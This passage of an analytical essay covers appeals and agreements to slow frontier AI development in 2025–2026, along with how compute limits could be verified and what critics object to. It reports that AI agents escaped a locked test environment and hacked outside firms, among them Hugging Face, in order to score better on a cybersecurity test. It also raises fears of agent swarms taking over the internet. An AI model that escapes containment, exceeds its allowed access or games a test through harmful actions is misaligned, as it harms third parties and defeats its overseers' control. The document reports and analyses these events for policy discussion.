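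Supporters of joint projects can answer that a monopoly is the best way to gain time for safety, and that if a halt allowed no laboratory at all, nobody would be doing the work that could end it safely. MAGIC is closer to a halt than it looks, because it includes a worldwide ban that exempts only its own laboratory, which would stop if it could not prove its models safe. Forethought's plan is much further from a halt, because it would fund larger training runs than companies would otherwise attempt and would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought says it would gladly accept AGI arriving earlier in return for more control over how AGI develops.

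A halt is easier to justify to foreigners than any of the projects, because it does not expose them to a new danger or put them under anyone's rule. But patients would wait longer for cures, and a country that wanted to develop its own advanced AI would have to give that up.

Someone would also have to decide when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues would give overall control to an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China, both of which must agree to any new step. Each could stop the other from relaxing the rules too soon, which protects everyone else as long as at least one of them remains cautious. But the two countries govern little more than a fifth of the world's people, and if both decided that superintelligence was safe enough to build, the rest would have no seat on the council from which to object.

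## Appeals by AI researchers and companies to slow the race, 2025 and 2026

An agreement to halt superintelligence would need supporters in both the United States and China. AI researchers are obvious candidates, since they understand the technology and read one another's work across borders. Thousands of people have signed appeals for restraint. But the largest appeal from inside the industry came mostly from employees of American companies, and they addressed it to the American government.

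### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The nearest equivalent to the Pugwash conferences is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where senior Chinese and Western scientists meet and issue joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* names among the participants Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work behind today's AI, and Andrew Yao, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing. All three have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

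In Beijing the scientists proposed red lines against developing AI that seeks power, deceives its makers, or copies or improves itself without human approval. In Venice they called AI safety a global public good and urged states to prepare for emergencies and support independent research on verification (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). They also suggested that countries could bar companies that ignore global standards from their markets.

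Yet Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* leaves the main check to "domestic authorities", to whom each developer would have to show that its systems will not cross the red lines. Although the scientists had met as a world community, they expected each government to judge its own companies at first, and said that states would later have to go further.

The Chinese participants are less free to speak out than the Western ones. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak openly about AI's dangers. Yao works at a state university, and a Chinese scientist who campaigned against his government's AI policy could lose much more than a job, as Sakharov did in the Soviet Union. Outsiders can't easily tell to what extent the Chinese participants clear their positions with officials.

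A Chinese scientist's signature is therefore weak evidence of what the scientist privately thinks, but better evidence of what the Chinese government permits. The government has let prominent scientists call for red lines, including in China. That doesn't commit it to anything, but American officials who assume that China would never discuss limits should take this into account.

### A prohibition, or the means to slow down

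In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included Hinton and Bengio, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. They did not say which government should impose the prohibition or which public had to agree. A cosmopolitan could take "public" to mean people everywhere, but nobody has a procedure for finding out what they all want.

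"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, is narrower. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. To score better on a cybersecurity test, they had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

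The signatories warn that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They say every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to use "if it ever becomes necessary".

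On launch day, the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy saved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). A day later it had 1,224, according to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, which also counts signatories by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are percentages of everyone who lists the company as their employer on LinkedIn, including lawyers and salespeople, so the share of researchers who signed was probably higher. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.

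OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman in 1945 had no such backing and never reached him. An employer's support makes it far more likely that officials will read a letter. But it also makes signing cheaper, so 1,224 signatures say less about what the signatories would give up than Szilard's 70 did. (Nearly a quarter of the first signatories still withheld their names, which suggests that some of them thought signing carried a risk.)

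The signatories had practical reasons for appealing to the American government. Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, a problem that Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised when he signed. Only governments can make treaties, and the American government has authority over most of the leading companies. Goodin sees national duties as an efficient way of dividing up everyone's general duties, and on his view people who want to protect humanity may properly start with the government they can influence. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". The signatories of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto had a similar fear.

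So the signatories seek a common good through one state, and the letter gives other countries no particular role. It would be consistent with the letter for Washington to design the tools with its allies and present them to everyone else, or to invite India and Brazil to help from the start.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Zvi quotes, thinks the letter is too soft. He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. Zvi agrees that the danger is worse than the letter suggests, but thinks fewer people would have signed if it had said so more explicitly.

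The Statement on Superintelligence and the halt proposed by Soares's institute put the burden of proof on developers, who may not go ahead until they can show that doing so is safe. The employees leave that burden with those who want to slow down. But people can sign either kind of appeal for very different reasons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so it might attract people who don't expect AI to escape control.

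IFP, a Washington think tank, examined the employees' claims. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found that much less is known about how much this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation. That seems right, because if the fear proves mistaken, the government will have lost only the modest cost of the requested research on inspections, which it may never use.

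### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones, and he compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He argues that today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

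He gives two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents, equally out of control, might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices from day to day.
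2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in order, but China enters only at the third. He also says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". So this is still the strategy of a democratic alliance, but with limits on the pace of development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he still backed export controls on chips.

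According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the proposal, and Altman promised to admit outside evaluators too. The two governments that mattered most, those of the United States and China, did not support it. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. The complaint has some basis, because a speed limit designed by democracies alone, combined with a chip embargo, would look to a Chinese official like a way of keeping China second.

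On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, where the companies could address other governments as well as their own. The Council can in principle bind every state, but it can't restrain China or the United States against their will because each has a veto, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when the Baruch Plan failed.

### The accord and the dialogue

Six days later Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

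In the earlier example of two countries deciding whether to race, a penalty for breaking an agreement made joint restraint stable. Auditors help companies move toward the same result by making cheating easier to notice, but the accord includes no penalty for it. The accord also commits companies to their own government and gives no role to anyone abroad.

The US-China agreement of the same month matters more to outsiders. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni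 Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

An incident channel could stop an accident from looking like an attack, though it wouldn't limit what either side builds. If an American company's AI agents shut down a hospital in Wuhan, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably appoint technical staff to handle the reports. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

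### November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is wider than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which said only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vague, because an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is involved in the decision but hardly makes it.

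Trump told the same summit that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. If he meant it literally, the shared limits that Amodei's third step needs cannot be achieved while he is president. But he also said that AI had some bad elements that people had to manage very carefully, and his government had just made a small agreement with China about one of them.

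The United States and China still disagreed over chips. That week the Commerce Department began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies had been using data centres abroad. Companies headquartered in the United States were exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. An American company can therefore build a data centre in Jakarta without the licence an Indonesian company would need. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

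In a sequel published the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argues, authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He still wants coordination with China, but the law he outlines is national. In a late-2026 statement, OpenAI similarly called for common standards without saying how Chinese laboratories would come to share them.

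### China's offer to other countries

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that the rest of the world could join, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year later President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create new historical injustices. He offered to help developing countries build up their AI, and later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

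China may benefit most from the organisation it has proposed. Countries that build their public services on Chinese models and cloud computing may come to depend on China, and may then support it when international bodies set technical standards. The proposal also focuses more on spreading AI than on restraining it. The Chinese government's close surveillance of its own citizens is another reason to doubt that it would protect everyone else's interests.

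Those are good reasons for suspicion, but the American offer invites similar suspicion. Washington showed in June that it could cut off foreign users overnight, and a model that a country has downloaded is much harder to take away. China's offer also matches what many governments want. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* found that, in consultations before one of 2026's international AI meetings, governments were the only group to rank building up countries' own capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

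For a cosmopolitan, China's proposal mainly addresses who shares the benefits and does little about the danger that an American or Chinese system would pose to people everywhere. A fair test of the proposal's purpose would be whether Beijing let the members inspect China's most capable models.

### What verifying a limit would require

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain number of arithmetic operations, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country had, where they were and what they were used for. How hard that is depends greatly on the limit.

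An H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice. In 90 days it can therefore perform about 3 × 10²¹. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling gives these rough figures for a run that lasts 90 days:

| Size of the run | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | about 320 | 0.45 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | about 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
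| 10²⁷ operations | about 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

The largest of these uses as much electricity as a city, and satellites could find the site and its power lines. The smallest uses as much as a few hundred American homes and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Proposals for joint AGI projects have set limits for outsiders at both ends of this range.

Counting registered chips is fairly easy. If a country had hidden 1% of them, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. But this would not reveal unregistered chips, so the inspectors would have to watch the factories too. That is easier because few companies can make the most advanced chips, though China now makes some of its own and would have to open its plants to foreigners.

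Power use and chip counts can be used to estimate the size of a data centre but not to determine its purpose. To address this, Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips occasionally record part of the model they are working on. The developer would later hand over a log of its training, and inspectors would repeat small pieces of the work to see whether the results matched the records. They could do this inside a secure room, so that neither side learned the other's methods.

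*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, identifies six largely independent approaches to verification, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI by combining these approaches. However, nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026), a guide for newcomers, the blogger josefely imagines the two countries combining such methods after an alarming accident. Having the devices ready by then would help a great deal, which is the employees' main argument for starting now.

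Every limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years. Roughly 400 chips could then do what once took 32,000. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under inspection.

A limit on training also doesn't address much of what worried the employees. A company can automate AI research by running thousands of copies of a model it has already trained. Inspectors would have to look at the work itself to tell whether a copy was designing a better AI or writing accounting software. Such inspection is probably the least workable part of verification at present, and the speed limits Amodei wants depend on it.

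Inspectors only need to catch violations early enough for the other side to respond. If one side needed six months of cheating to gain a decisive advantage and inspectors noticed within two, the other would have four months to respond. If AI improved so quickly that two months were enough, as Aschenbrenner fears, the same inspections would come too late.

### Whether restraint gives China the lead

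The most common objection to these appeals is that if America slows down, China will overtake it. Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their governments should not squander it.

A country that slows down alone and refuses to be overtaken can gain no more time for safety than its lead. If America is eight months ahead and halves its speed while China continues at full speed, China catches up after 16 months. America has by then done eight months' worth of work, so slowing down has given it eight extra months for safety. If it slowed down more sharply, China would catch up sooner and the gain would still be eight months, which is less than the year or two Amodei wanted.

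If chip controls held China to three-quarters of its full speed, it would need 32 months to catch up, and America would gain 16 months. This explains why Amodei combines a slowdown with export controls. But Beijing regards those controls as hostile, so they make the third step of his plan harder. If both countries agreed to slow equally, America would keep its lead for as long as the agreement lasted, and the two could gain more time than either could alone.

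The size of the real lead is uncertain. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to matter much, while McGuire says it is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both could be right, because China may be wrong to believe that.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues. He reasonably objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it, and asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, factories and allies also matter. But someone who doubts that a lead would be decisive should be less afraid of losing one, and so find a slowdown easier to accept.

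This objection does not apply to the employees' letter, because developing inspection tools does not slow anyone down. It is stronger against a ban that only some countries obey, and the Statement on Superintelligence does not explain how every country would come to obey the ban it calls for.

Many Americans would accept some delay. In a poll from October 2026 that josefely cites, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said too slow. The pollsters didn't ask what people would accept if China kept going, the question that divides American leaders.

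### Whether the leading companies would gain

Other critics doubt the motives behind the appeals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. He doesn't want the industry to regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would stifle new companies, which can't afford to comply.

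The point about cost has some merit. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or 0.4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year but 20% for one that takes in $1 billion. Lawmakers could avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the largest models.

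Audits and embedded evaluators probably favour rich companies. A limit on how capable models may be would burden those companies more, because it would hold back the leader while the others caught up. A leader that cared only about profit would oppose such a limit, so critics need to look at which rules Anthropic supports.

Amodei's record is some evidence that he is sincere. He asked the Senate for testing and auditing in 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead, so he can't have adopted the idea merely to protect a lead. The employees' motives are also mixed, since many own shares in companies that might benefit from less intense competition. But the signatories work for several rival companies, and the same rules can't benefit all of them.

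The American Conservative also questions the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei gave as an example. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister, the company's president. These ties are a good reason to let somebody other than the companies choose their evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong. If foreign governments chose some of the evaluators, people outside the United States would also have an observer inside the laboratories, but Washington might object to showing foreigners its most valuable technology.
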